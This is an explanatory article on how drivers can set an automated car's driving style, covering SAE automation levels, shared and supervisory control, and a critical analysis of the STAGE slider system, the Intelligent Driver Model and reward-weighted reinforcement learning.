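# Setting an Autonomous Car's Driving Style: Shared Control, Driver Intervention, Attention and Safety

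## What the driver sets and what the car decides

Some automated cars let the person on board choose how the car drives while software does the steering, accelerating and braking. A "style setting" is anything a person sets to change the car's driving without touching the wheel or the pedals, such as a slider, a menu of named profiles, a margin over the speed limit or a spoken instruction. Most style settings range from cautious to aggressive. More aggressive driving is faster, closer to other vehicles and quicker to overtake. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a research system with a slider that sets a single number on this scale, and Tesla sells cars with named profiles that run from Sloth to Mad Max.

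Suppose a woman is going home on a motorway with such a system switched on and the slider near its cautious end. Her car catches up with a lorry doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h), slows to the same speed and follows 50 metres behind. The gaps in the next lane are too short for the car to pull out at this setting. She is late, so she moves the slider towards the aggressive end. The car closes up on the lorry, pulls into a gap that would have been too short at the cautious setting, passes, and settles at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). She has not steered, braked or asked for an overtake. If the road stays clear, the higher speed saves her a little over two minutes over the next 20 kilometres. When she catches up with other traffic, her car will follow it more closely than before, and she must still notice if the car in front brakes hard and hers does not.

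### Three levels of driving

Schaap (2012), a thesis on how drivers handle unexpected situations, cites a 1970 task analysis that divided driving into 45 subtasks and more than 1,700 elementary actions. The usual way to organize them is a three-level scheme that the Dutch psychologist John Michon proposed in 1971 and revised in 1985.

At the strategic level, the driver chooses the destination, arrival time and route. At the tactical level, the driver manoeuvres among other road users, which includes turning, overtaking and keeping a suitable distance from surrounding traffic. At the operational level, the driver controls the vehicle directly through the steering wheel, clutch and pedals. Each level normally sets the goals for the one below. For example, a route may require a left turn at a junction. The turn requires a certain lane and speed, which determine the angle of the steering wheel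 and the pressure on the accelerator.

A style setting belongs at the tactical level. It changes how the car carries out manoeuvres and which opportunities for them it takes, without the driver choosing each one. It does not change the destination or specify a steering angle. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes the tactical level as receiving a manoeuvre, such as a merge, and turning it into a target for the operational level: a speed to reach, or a distance to keep from the vehicle ahead. The woman on the motorway changed these targets, but not her route, when she moved the slider.

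The driver's reason for changing the style setting belongs one level higher, at the strategic level. This is where Schaap places the overall goals of a trip, such as hurrying or enjoying the ride. A person driving by hand acts on a hurry one situation at a time, by choosing gaps and overtaking, and can stop hurrying for a moment beside a school. With a style setting, the driver states the wish once and the software acts on it from then on. A good deal depends on whether the software acts as she would have.

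Michon suggested in 1985 that events at a lower level can also force a change at a higher one. Schaap gives two examples: a blocked road makes the driver pick another route, and on a slippery road, regaining control of the car takes priority over every other goal. Schaap also noted that few researchers had tested this part of the model. A style setting carries preferences only from higher levels to lower ones. If the road turns icy, a slider still set to "hurry" doesn't help, and either the software detects the change or the driver has to act.

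### The older version: adaptive cruise control

Drivers have long given their cars tactical targets. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down behind a slower vehicle. It typically also lets the driver choose how closely to follow, usually from a few settings on a button. The driver sets this as a time gap, which is the number of seconds between the car ahead passing a point and the driver's own car reaching it.

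The time gap a driver picks applies at all speeds, and the car multiplies it by its current speed to get the distance. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 1 second is 30 metres and a gap of 2 seconds is 60 metres. At 15 metres per second, roughly town speed, the same two settings give 15 and 30 metres.

Abbink and colleagues give adaptive cruise control as an example of a machine whose abilities may stop at the operational level or below. It can hold a gap, but the driver decides whether to change lanes and does the steering. A more capable system also selects manoeuvres, so its style setting can affect whether the car overtakes at all. The setting is also vaguer than a two-second gap, which anyone can check with a watch, because a slider at 70 per cent has no unit. The slider is a simpler control, but the driver can't say exactly what she has asked for, because one movement may change speed,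 following distance and readiness to overtake together, in proportions fixed by the designers or the training data.

### Who has to watch the road

The level of automation determines what a person may do while the car drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines the standard scale of six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE counts Levels 0 to 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here because at Level 3 the system takes over the whole driving task while it is on.

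Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Adding lane centring, so that the system steers and controls speed at the same time, makes it Level 2, or supervised driving. According to Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver at this level must supervise whenever the system is on and be ready to take control at any moment, "with or without warning". A warning may not come because the system may fail to detect the hazard.

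The legal position is similar in countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible for controlling the vehicle throughout. That responsibility includes the tactical functions, which the regulation defines as the driver's real-time planning of manoeuvres. Under this regulation, the woman was responsible for the overtake even though her car chose when to pass the lorry.

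At Level 3, conditional automation, she could look away. The system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, and signals her to take over when it reaches the limit of those conditions or fails. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's table, which calls her the "fallback-ready user". She need not watch the road, but she must be awake, in her seat and able to respond.

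At Level 4 the system never relies on a person on board to take over, even after a warning. If something goes wrong, it must handle the problem itself, for example by stopping in a safe place. It may work only on certain roads, in certain towns or in certain weather, while Level 5 has no such limits. "Driverless operation" means Level 4, where nobody in the car has to watch and a passenger can sleep.

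Changing the style setting does not change a car's SAE level. In the introduction to *STAGE*, Liu and colleagues state that drivers must stay vigilant and ready to take control whenever the system is running. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives a test for any arrangement: if you have to pay attention, you are still driving, even when the car is helping to steer, brake or accelerate. The levels describe how the driving task is divided between driver and car, but who is to blame for a crash at Level 3 or 4 depends on national law.

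### Supervising, sharing and trading

The woman with the slider doesn't steer, but she still helps control the car. Engineers call her role supervisory control, an idea William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced in a 1967 study of remotely operated robots. As Abbink and colleagues recount it, a human supervisor sets the intermediate goals, and the machine needs only enough autonomy to reach some goals unaided.

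Sheridan, in *Automation*, later divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. On the motorway, the driver plans by choosing a route, and moving the slider is a form of programming. She monitors both the road and the car's behaviour, and diagnoses whether the car is hanging back because of the setting or because it has detected something she hasn't seen. She intervenes by braking, taking the wheel or moving the slider again, and after a few weeks she has learned which setting suits which road. The slider makes programming easier, but she still has to monitor the car, and diagnosis may get harder because a car with several styles has more than one way of behaving normally.

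Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), as quoted by Abbink and colleagues, distinguishes shared control from traded control. Control is shared when the human and the computer are active at the same time, and traded when they are active at different times. Supervised driving as most people know it is traded control, since the system drives until the driver grabs the wheel, and the driver later switches the system back on. A clear case of shared control is a steering wheel that a person and a motor turn together, so that the driver can feel through her hands which way the system is steering.

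The slider is harder to classify. It loosely resembles shared control, because the driver's preference and the software's decisions both affect the car's motion at the same moment. But Abbink and colleagues say that in shared control each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intention, without waiting to see what the vehicle does. A slider doesn't meet this standard, since the driver finds out what "more aggressive" means only when the car pulls out. It fits better under what they call traded control between task levels, where the human sets a goal and the machine does the lower-level work, which is close to supervisory control.

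The driver and the car could also share tactical decisions, such as when to change lanes. In one proposed design, the indicator lever might become stiff when a lane change is a bad idea and move freely when it is a good one. The driver would then feel the car's assessment while deciding, which a slider set ten minutes earlier can't provide.

According to Abbink and colleagues, trading control works well when the machine can reliably recognise every situation that needs a human and alert the driver in good time, because the driver can then safely attend to something else. Level 3 automation depends on this ability. They expect sharing control to be safer where the machine's limits shift quickly and without notice, since the driver stays involved throughout. They concede that solid evidence for this is lacking, partly because researchers, themselves included, have mostly compared shared control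 with manual control instead of with traded control.

### Four arrangements and three questions

To judge what a style setting adds, one needs something to compare it with. Four arrangements cover the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who steers and controls speed | Who decides the style | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Driver | Driver, moment by moment | Driver |
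| Supervised driving, fixed style | System | Manufacturer | Driver |
| Supervised driving, style setting | System | Driver, within the manufacturer's range | Driver |
| Driverless operation | System | Manufacturer or operator, perhaps with some choice for the passenger | System |

Conditional automation falls between supervised driving and driverless operation, with a person who may look away but must come back when called.

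Only the comparison between the two kinds of supervised driving isolates the effect of the setting. If cars with a slider crash less often than cars that people drive by hand, the reason may be the automation rather than the slider, and the slider could even be making crashes slightly more likely. Crash figures for supervised driving in general cannot show the slider's effect unless they also record which driving style was in use.

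The setting raises three questions. The first is which parts of the car's behaviour it changes, by how much, and what the software will not do at any setting. The second is how much attention it saves. UNECE says Level 2 systems reduce the driver's workload and, in the same introduction, requires the driver to monitor the road and the system permanently, so any saving has to come from something other than reduced monitoring. It might come from fewer takeovers, if the car drives more as its owner would, but choosing and adjusting the setting also takes some attention. The third is whether the arrangement is safe, both for a driver who chooses a shorter gap and for the people in the car ahead, who did not choose it.

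## How a driving model learns a single style value

The driving software must link each slider position to speeds, gaps and manoeuvres. Engineers could define these links by hand, for example by assigning a time gap and a top speed to each position. STAGE, the research system with the slider, learns them from recordings of people driving. Liu and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an published the peer-reviewed account in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in February 2026.

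The network learns by imitation learning, which trains it to do what a human driver did in the same situation. Differences in driving style make this harder. If half the recorded drivers pass a slow car and half stay behind, a network that can output only one path may produce one between the two, which no driver chose. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such in-between paths in a planner of this kind. STAGE adds an input, the style value, which indicates which recorded choice to copy.

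### Scoring recorded driving

Liu and colleagues judged very aggressive driving too risky to record in real cars, so their drivers used a Logitech G923 steering wheel and pedals in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that generates roads and traffic. The other cars reacted to the drivers because each followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

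The drivers were told to vary their style. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, they might go without slowing down on one run and wait for a clear road on another. On a straight road, they might follow a slow car or overtake it. This gives the network many contrasting examples, but the recordings show acted styles rather than the drivers' habits. The aggressive end of the slider therefore represents what some people did when asked to drive aggressively in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. The paper doesn't report how many drivers took part or how many hours they drove.

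The next step is to decide which recorded moments are more aggressive than others. People could judge this, but Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid the labour and wrote a scoring rule instead. They describe its terms in words, which come to the following:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot \text{speed} + w_2 \cdot \text{throttle} + \left[\frac{w_3}{\text{distance}} + w_4 \cdot \text{lane deviation}\right]_{\text{only within 20 m}}$$

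Here $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights, whose values Liu and colleagues do not give. The speed and throttle terms always apply, but the two terms in brackets apply only when the nearest other vehicle is less than 20 metres away. One grows as that vehicle gets closer, and the other grows as the car moves away from its lane line, which they treat as a sign of overtaking.

A threshold in metres corresponds to different time gaps at different speeds. Twenty metres is 2 seconds at 10 metres per second, but only 0.8 seconds at 25 metres per second. If the woman on the motorway halved her 50-metre gap behind the lorry, the closeness term would stay at zero. In a traffic jam, the same term would be large for every car in the queue, even if its driver were patient.

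Anyone can inspect the rule, and Liu and colleagues point out that users could change it or replace it with human judgements. They expect it to perform about as well as human judges, but report no comparison. In *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, five professional annotators saw pairs of trajectories from two competing models, without knowing which model produced which, and picked the trajectory that better fitted the requested style or declared a tie. Both trajectories in a pair came from the same scene, whereas STAGE draws its pairs at random from the whole dataset, so its rule may compare a left turn with a straight road.

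### From comparisons to a number

STAGE turns these comparisons into a style value using the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the model as a way to convert many noisy comparisons into one ranking scale, and notes that it underlies much of the work on learning from people's preferences. Chess ratings apply the same idea by giving each player a number and using the difference between two players' numbers to predict who will win.

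In STAGE the contestants are recorded moments of driving. Each consists of a state $x$, meaning the road, the other vehicles and the car's own motion, and an action $a$, meaning the planned path and the steering and pedal signals. A network assigns a style value $V(x,a)$ to each moment. The probability that one moment is more aggressive than another is

$$P\big((x^+,a^+) \succ (x^-,a^-)\big) = \frac{e^{V(x^+,a^+)}}{e^{V(x^+,a^+)} + e^{V(x^-,a^-)}}$$

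The plus sign marks the moment with the higher score under the rule, the minus sign marks the other moment, and $\succ$ means "is more aggressive than". The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

Suppose the network gives the first moment a value of 0.8 and the second a value of −0.2. Then $e^{0.8}$ is 2.23 and $e^{-0.2}$ is 0.82, so the probability is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.82), or 0.73. The network agrees with the rule, though not strongly. Training penalizes it by the preference loss

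$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from the dataset and log is the natural logarithm. For this pair the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the network had given the two values the other way round, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network to bring the average loss down, which pushes the values of more aggressive moments up and those of calmer moments down.

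The formula uses only the difference between two values. Values of 100.8 and 99.8 would give the same 0.73, so the comparisons don't establish a zero point or a natural unit. Liu and colleagues rescale the finished values to run from −1 to 1 and call 0 regular driving. A setting of 0.8 means more aggressive driving than 0.4, but not twice as aggressive.

STAGE may not need comparisons, since the rule already produces a score for every moment. Comparisons are most useful when people can rank two things but cannot put a number on either, whereas a formula can score both. Comparisons do prevent a few extreme scores from stretching the whole scale, because only the order counts, and they leave room for human judges later. Liu and colleagues did not test the simpler option of feeding the rule's score to the network directly.

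### Learning to drive with the value

Two drivers can act differently in the same place for reasons other than style. In Liu and colleagues' example of a roundabout, a driver's speed reflects aggressiveness, while small steering corrections keep the car on the circle. STAGE therefore uses an encoder, a small network, to compress each recorded state and action into a style value and a latent variable $z$. The latent variable is a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning that stores whatever else the network needs to reproduce the action.

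The main network is a Transformer, a design that weighs many inputs against each other. It receives map images, sensor readings, the recent paths of the car and its neighbours, and the encoder's summary of style and everything else. From these it produces a planned path together with steering, throttle and brake signals. Training minimizes three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{mae} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{vae}$$

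- $\mathcal{L}_{mae}$ is the imitation loss, the average absolute difference between the network's action $\hat{a}$ and the human's recorded action $a$.
- $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the preference loss explained above, which makes the style value follow the aggressiveness rule.
- $\mathcal{L}_{vae}$ measures how far the distribution of $z$, given a state and an action, lies from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
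- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that set how much the second and third losses count against the first.

The third loss pulls $z$ towards zero during training. When the car drives by itself, there is no human action to encode, so STAGE switches the encoder off and sets $z$ to zero, which should select the most typical and best-practised behaviour. The style value now comes from the person at the slider. Nothing in the loss strictly prevents $z$ from also storing information about aggressiveness, which would weaken the slider, but the third loss penalises storing anything there.

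Replacing the encoder with a slider can also take the network beyond its training data. During training, each style value corresponds to what a person did in that scene. A driver with a slider can choose any value in any scene, including combinations that few or no recordings contain, such as 1.0 at a crowded junction. The network then has to extrapolate, and imitation learning offers little assurance about the result. In the one crowded right turn that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the planned paths stayed fairly conservative at all three settings shown, which is reassuring but only for a single scene.

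### Why a continuous value

Liu and colleagues want the style value to be continuous, so that a driver can make small changes, and monotonic, so that a higher value always means more aggressive driving. They argue that earlier systems lacked one or the other of these properties.

Many of those systems sort driving into three classes, usually aggressive, normal and conservative. A driver who finds normal too timid and aggressive too rough has no suitable option, and the car's behaviour can change abruptly when the class changes. Adding useful classes is difficult. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 clips of real driving with these three classes, using scene-specific rules and a model that answers questions about video. When they tried finer levels, the classes often became ambiguous or overlapped.

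Zheng and colleagues found a more basic fault in the StyleDrive labels. In clips labelled "conservative", the median speed was 0.45 metres per second, well below walking pace, and the car was almost stationary in 77.5 per cent of them. Any driver looks cautious while stopped at a red light. The labels had almost no relation to how hard drivers accelerated, with an effect size of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with an effect of 0.275 for the identity of the driver, but the comparison is uneven because the first figure comes from human drivers in different scenes and the second from 16 "drivers", nearly all of them software planners, in the same scenes. The finding about red lights does not depend on this comparison. It counts against these particular labels more than against classes in general, because a continuous value could have the same error if it came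 from a rule that rewards speed.

The alternative to classes is an unconstrained latent space, in which a generative model learns its own variables for the differences between drivers. Changing one of these variables changes how the car drives, but training gives them no particular meaning. One variable may mix speed with lane position, and increasing it may make the car faster at first and then slower, so it would work poorly as a slider. The preference loss solves this by reserving one variable for aggressiveness and forcing it to follow the rule's ranking.

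Even a monotonic control can be uneven. Zheng and colleagues built a planner with a style coefficient from 0 to 1 and measured how harshly it accelerated, braked and changed acceleration, on a scale where human drivers score 0. For their most aggressive style, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.53, 1.50, 2.78 and 3.24 as they raised the coefficient in steps of 0.25. The third step raised the score about twenty times as much as the first. A driver would find that such a slider has little effect at the low end and a large effect in the middle.

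STAGE has no comparable measurement. Liu and colleagues instead show nine planned paths, one for each of three style values in three scenes. In a left turn, higher values produced longer paths for the next second, meaning higher speeds. In a right turn, higher values sometimes led the car into a different lane. On a straight road, the car stayed behind others at low values and overtook at high ones. These results fit the intended ranking. The straight-road scene also shows a limit on continuity, because a car either overtakes or does not, so at some point on the slider a tiny movement must change the decision. In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) also define style as a point in a continuous range, but they tested only three points, each fixed for a whole run, and left continuous adjustment to future work.

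Liu and colleagues also tested whether STAGE can reproduce a human's changing style. They recorded a person driving and used STAGE's style module to compute that person's style value from moment to moment. They then fed this sequence to STAGE and to a rival model with three discrete styles. To compare the style of each model's driving with the original sequence, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two sequences rise and fall in the same order. STAGE's correlation was closer to 1, and the discrete model showed sudden jumps.

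The design favours STAGE. Its own style module set the standard, and each method's module then scored that method's driving, so the two results were measured differently. A high score for STAGE mainly shows that its driving fits its own module's measure of style. The discrete model was also at a small disadvantage because three levels cannot reproduce the order of a finely graded sequence. Even a perfect three-level copy would reach a correlation of at most about 0.94. A blind comparison by human judges would have been better evidence, because what matters is whether people see the style they asked for.

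### Does control of style improve safety?

Liu and colleagues ran STAGE and five other methods through 20 randomly generated scenarios in the simulator and recorded the percentage of the distance each completed safely. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across scenarios.

| Method | Can the driver set the style? | Mean completion | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGE | Yes, continuously | 92.1% | ±20.1 |
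| CVAE | No | 83.4% | ±15.4 |
| CVAE with discrete styles | Yes, three classes | 78.6% | ±28.6 |
| Behavioural cloning with preference style | Yes, continuously | 62.1% | ±25.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | No | 51.0% | ±22.8 |
| GAIL | No | 42.6% | ±28.8 |

Behavioural cloning is plain imitation. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) adds a latent variable like STAGE's $z$. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one network to drive and a second to tell the first network's driving from a human's. The human expert completed every scenario.

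Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that human drivers enhance safety by controlling the driving style dynamically. They cite the good results of STAGE and the CVAE with discrete styles, both of which let the driver intervene. But the CVAE without style control had a mean score 4.8 points higher than the one with discrete styles, which we would not expect if style control were what made these systems safer.

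The spreads are also too wide to conclude much from the smaller differences. With 20 scenarios, the standard error of each mean is its spread divided by the square root of 20, which is 4.5 points for STAGE and 3.4 for the CVAE. STAGE's lead of 8.7 points over the CVAE has a standard error of about 5.7, so chance could plausibly account for it. The same is true of the CVAE's lead over its discrete version. STAGE's mean of 92.1 and spread of 20.1 would fit roughly 17 completed runs and three that ended about halfway. If so, three or four more such failures would have erased its lead over the CVAE.

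Two results are firmer. STAGE beat the version without the latent variable by 30 points, about four standard errors, so separating style from other variation seems to matter a lot for competent driving. Adding the preference-based style value also raised the mean in both available comparisons, by 11.1 points for behavioural cloning and 8.7 for the CVAE. This suggests that training with a style value makes the model drive better, but it doesn't show what happens when a person moves the slider.

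The paper does not say how the slider was set during the tests, which readers would need to know to judge the benefit of controlling the style. If it stayed at 0, nobody was controlling the style, so the result cannot show that benefit. If a person moved it, they could have slowed the car before a difficult spot, so the comparison with methods that had no slider was partly a comparison between driving with and without human help. A direct test would run the same network at several fixed settings and again with a person adjusting the slider.

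Liu and colleagues also argue that the methods trained with style values were safer because they drove more comfortably, with less heavy throttle and less frequent braking. The results in their own table count against this inference. Behavioural cloning with preference style was among the smoothest methods but completed only 62.1 per cent of the distance, while the plain CVAE braked often and completed 83.4 per cent.

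*StyleDrive* tests this more directly. Hao and colleagues ran one trained planner on the same scenes three times, with the style fixed at aggressive, normal or conservative. Its score for avoiding collisions, where 100 is perfect, was 97.38 when aggressive, 97.66 when normal and 98.23 when conservative. When they gave the planner the style label of the human driver in each scene, it scored 97.81, so copying people's changes of style was less safe than driving conservatively throughout. The differences are small, Hao and colleagues report no measure of spread, and the other vehicles in the simulation replayed recorded movements without reacting. Still, the score rose as the fixed style became more cautious, as common sense would predict. Control of style can make driving safer or more dangerous, depending on the style the driver chooses.

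### One value in different scenes

The main limitation Liu and colleagues admit is that the same style value can feel different in different situations. One value can make the car accelerate fully from a standstill and turn slowly at a junction. A driver may find the first aggressive and the second timid, and may have to keep moving the slider to get driving that feels consistent.

The scoring rule partly explains this. It adds up quantities that mean different things in different places, so very different moments can get equal scores. For example, with invented weights, the score could be speed in metres per second divided by 10, plus twice the throttle, plus, within 20 metres of another vehicle, 10 divided by the distance and the lane deviation in metres.

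| Moment | Speed | Throttle | Nearest vehicle | Lane deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard start on an empty road | 2 m/s | 100% | None nearby | 0 m | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 |
| Slow turn at a busy junction | 5 m/s | 20% | 10 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.2 |
| Calm cruise on a motorway | 30 m/s | 30% | 60 m | 0 m | 3.0 + 0.6 = 3.6 |

Under these weights, the hard start and the slow turn get the same score, so a network trained on the rule learns to give them the same style value. The calm cruise scores higher than both only because motorways are fast. Other weights would produce other ties, but no fixed set of weights can make a given speed indicate the same driving style on every road.

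Speed is an especially poor guide to style. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the driver's identity explained about half a per cent of the variation in average speed, but 46 per cent of the variation in sideways jerk, which is how suddenly a car's sideways acceleration changes. Road and traffic determined the speed almost entirely. *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found much the same among human drivers. The 100 drivers took the same car along the same 22-kilometre route in Changchun, China, and the most common speeds were about 55 km/h in the city and 110 km/h on the motorway. A rule based on raw speed would treat nearly everyone as far more aggressive on the motorway.

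Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of style. After the drive, most of Zhang's participants rated themselves as more aggressive on the motorway than in the city. An expert who had ridden with them gave nearly the same ratings for both, because he was comparing each driver with other drivers on the same road. STAGE's rule is closer to how the participants judged style. A driver who wants to set a slider once and leave it alone needs the expert's method, under which a fairly assertive driver stays fairly assertive on every road.

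*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), a dataset of everyday driving by 465 people, offers a possible remedy. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may mistake the effects of a road or a situation for a driver's style, so they label behaviour relative to the situation. They sort the recordings into six kinds of driving, such as following another car, curves and stop-and-go traffic. Within each kind, they label a measure such as closeness as high above the 80th percentile and low below the 20th. A driver could understand a style value built this way, since a setting of 70 could mean driving more assertively than 70 per cent of people do in the same situation. Wang and colleagues use the percentiles to label data and have not tried them as a control for a car.

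If STAGE compared only pairs from the same kind of scene, a value of 0.5 at a junction would not necessarily mean the same style as 0.5 on a motorway. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between values, so all the junction values could shift up or down together without affecting any comparison. The percentile method avoids this by giving each kind of scene the same scale from the start.

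Even with a common scale for all scenes, the driver's own preferences would still vary. In the user study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), people rated several driving styles in four tasks, and the style they preferred changed with the context. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that, in earlier recordings, drivers consistently overrode their car's speed control at a few particular curves on their commute but not at other, similar ones. Neither a single slider position nor a separate position for every type of scene could satisfy such a driver.

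Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, built a system that learns the driver's preferred speed for each stretch of road. It records where the driver presses a pedal or changes the set speed. When the driver uses a pedal, the system extends the correction backwards by up to three seconds of travel, because people react late, and then averages the driver's speed with its own, because people overreact. The result becomes the car's planned speed for that stretch on the next trip. In a driving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove the same route several times. They intervened significantly less often with the learning system than with the ordinary one, and were significantly more satisfied. The method adjusts only speed and needs repeated trips over the same road, so it suits a commute better than a holiday trip.

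Liu and colleagues suggest better scoring rules that account for the type of scene, and perhaps style values with several dimensions or instructions in ordinary language. They also describe STAGE as a way of driving that takes little attention. That description fits a slider the driver sets once at the start of a trip much better than one the driver has to move at every junction.

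## Other ways to build in a style setting

STAGE learns from recordings how its slider should change the driving. An engineer can instead write a formula and let the user change the numbers in it, train a network on several goals and let the user weight them, or train a model that takes requests in ordinary language. These designs differ in what a person can ask for and in whether a request can loosen the rules meant to prevent collisions.

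### Parameters of a hand-written controller

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula that moved the other cars in STAGE's simulator, is a good example of a hand-written controller. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, where they used it to study traffic jams. Its output is the acceleration or braking of one car at one moment, so it can also serve as the basis of a cruise control, as in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009). In the notation of *Micro- and Macrosimulation of Freeway Traffic*, slightly simplified, the acceleration is

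$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, $s$ the actual gap to the vehicle ahead and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. The last term slows the car when the actual gap is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$:

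$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The standstill gap $s_0$ is the distance the car keeps in a stationary queue, $T$ is the time gap, $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind another at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the last term is zero. With a standstill gap of 2 metres, a time gap of 1 second gives a desired gap of 2 + 30 × 1 = 32 metres, and a time gap of 2 seconds gives 2 + 30 × 2 = 62 metres. The user enters one number in a familiar unit, and the result is easy to work out by hand.

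The car does not settle at exactly that distance, however. In steady following its acceleration is zero, and solving the first equation for the gap gives $s = s^*/\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^\delta}$. The actual gap therefore also depends on the desired speed:

| Desired speed | Gap at 30 m/s, time gap 1 s | Gap at 30 m/s, time gap 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 55 m | 106 m |
| 144 km/h | 39 m | 75 m |

If a driver raises her desired speed from 120 to 144 km/h without changing the time gap, her car will follow 16 metres closer at the shorter setting. Settings can therefore interact even in a formula with only a few numbers, though a designer could correct for this.

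The closing-speed term matters when the car comes up behind slower traffic. Treiber and his co-authors used a maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s². With these values, closing at 5 metres per second adds 68 metres to the desired gap, raising it from 32 to 100 metres for a driver who chose a 1-second time gap. Doubling both values would halve the addition, and the car would brake later and harder. These two values are therefore also style settings, though few drivers could say what rate of braking they find comfortable.

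The formula normally keeps braking near the comfortable rate, but *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) notes that the car brakes harder if the gap becomes too small. This gives the driver some protection at any setting. Her choice of style still affects safety, because the time gap she chooses helps determine what counts as too small. If the software accepted a time gap of 0.3 seconds, the formula would use it as the target.

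The larger weakness is that the IDM only controls how a car follows the one ahead. It doesn't steer, change lanes or wait at junctions, so a complete car needs further rules, each with its own parameters. A manufacturer could tie all these parameters to one slider, but the driver would then no longer have a setting in seconds, the time gap's familiar unit.

### Weights on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network drives in a simulator, a reward function scores each moment, and training makes actions that lead to a higher total score more likely. Engineers usually combine speed, comfort and other goals into one score with fixed weights, which determine the car's style. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) keeps the rewards separate and lets the user set the weights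 after training.

The user enters four numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Someone in a hurry who gets carsick might choose 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort. Each weight applies to a separate reward:

- **Speed** earns most when the car matches a target based on the speed limit. Driving above the target loses as much as driving equally far below it.
- **Comfort** falls with every abrupt change in steering, throttle, speed or acceleration.
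- **Aggressiveness** rises with hard acceleration and fast turning, with a deduction for switching rapidly between throttle and brake.
- **Efficiency** favours a light throttle, gentle acceleration and steady progress.

The aggressiveness weight has a narrower meaning than STAGE's slider. It rewards sporty handling but not following closely or overtaking, so users have no weight they can raise to make the car take smaller gaps.

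A single network, or policy, handles every combination of weights. During training, each drive starts with randomly chosen weights, which the network receives along with its view of the road. A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward for each goal separately, and the weights determine how much each prediction counts. The training method also reuses recorded driving under different weights, so the network can learn from the same stretch of fast, jerky driving what to do when speed matters and what to avoid when comfort matters.

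A fifth reward, called the core reward, has no slider. It favours progress along the route and braking for hazards, and penalizes collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and exceeding the speed limit. Surmann and colleagues say that it keeps driving stable and safe whatever the user prefers, but its penalties do not rule out collisions. In their settings, a collision deducts 5 points, or 8.5 for hitting a fixed object, plus an amount that grows with the force of the impact. Ending the drive early deducts another 5. At full weight, the speed reward can add 1.75 points ten times a second, or 17.5 points per second. A light collision therefore deducts fewer points than the car can gain in one second at the target speed. The loss of later rewards is a stronger deterrent, since a collision ends the drive. After training, nothing in the method checks an action before the car carries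 it out.

Surmann and colleagues trained and tested the system in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in four virtual towns with varying weather. The network received the next point on the route, the speed limit, the car's motion and a front-camera image in which every pixel carried a label such as "road" or "vehicle". When it received ordinary colour images instead, the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for errors, fell from 42 to 23 out of 100.

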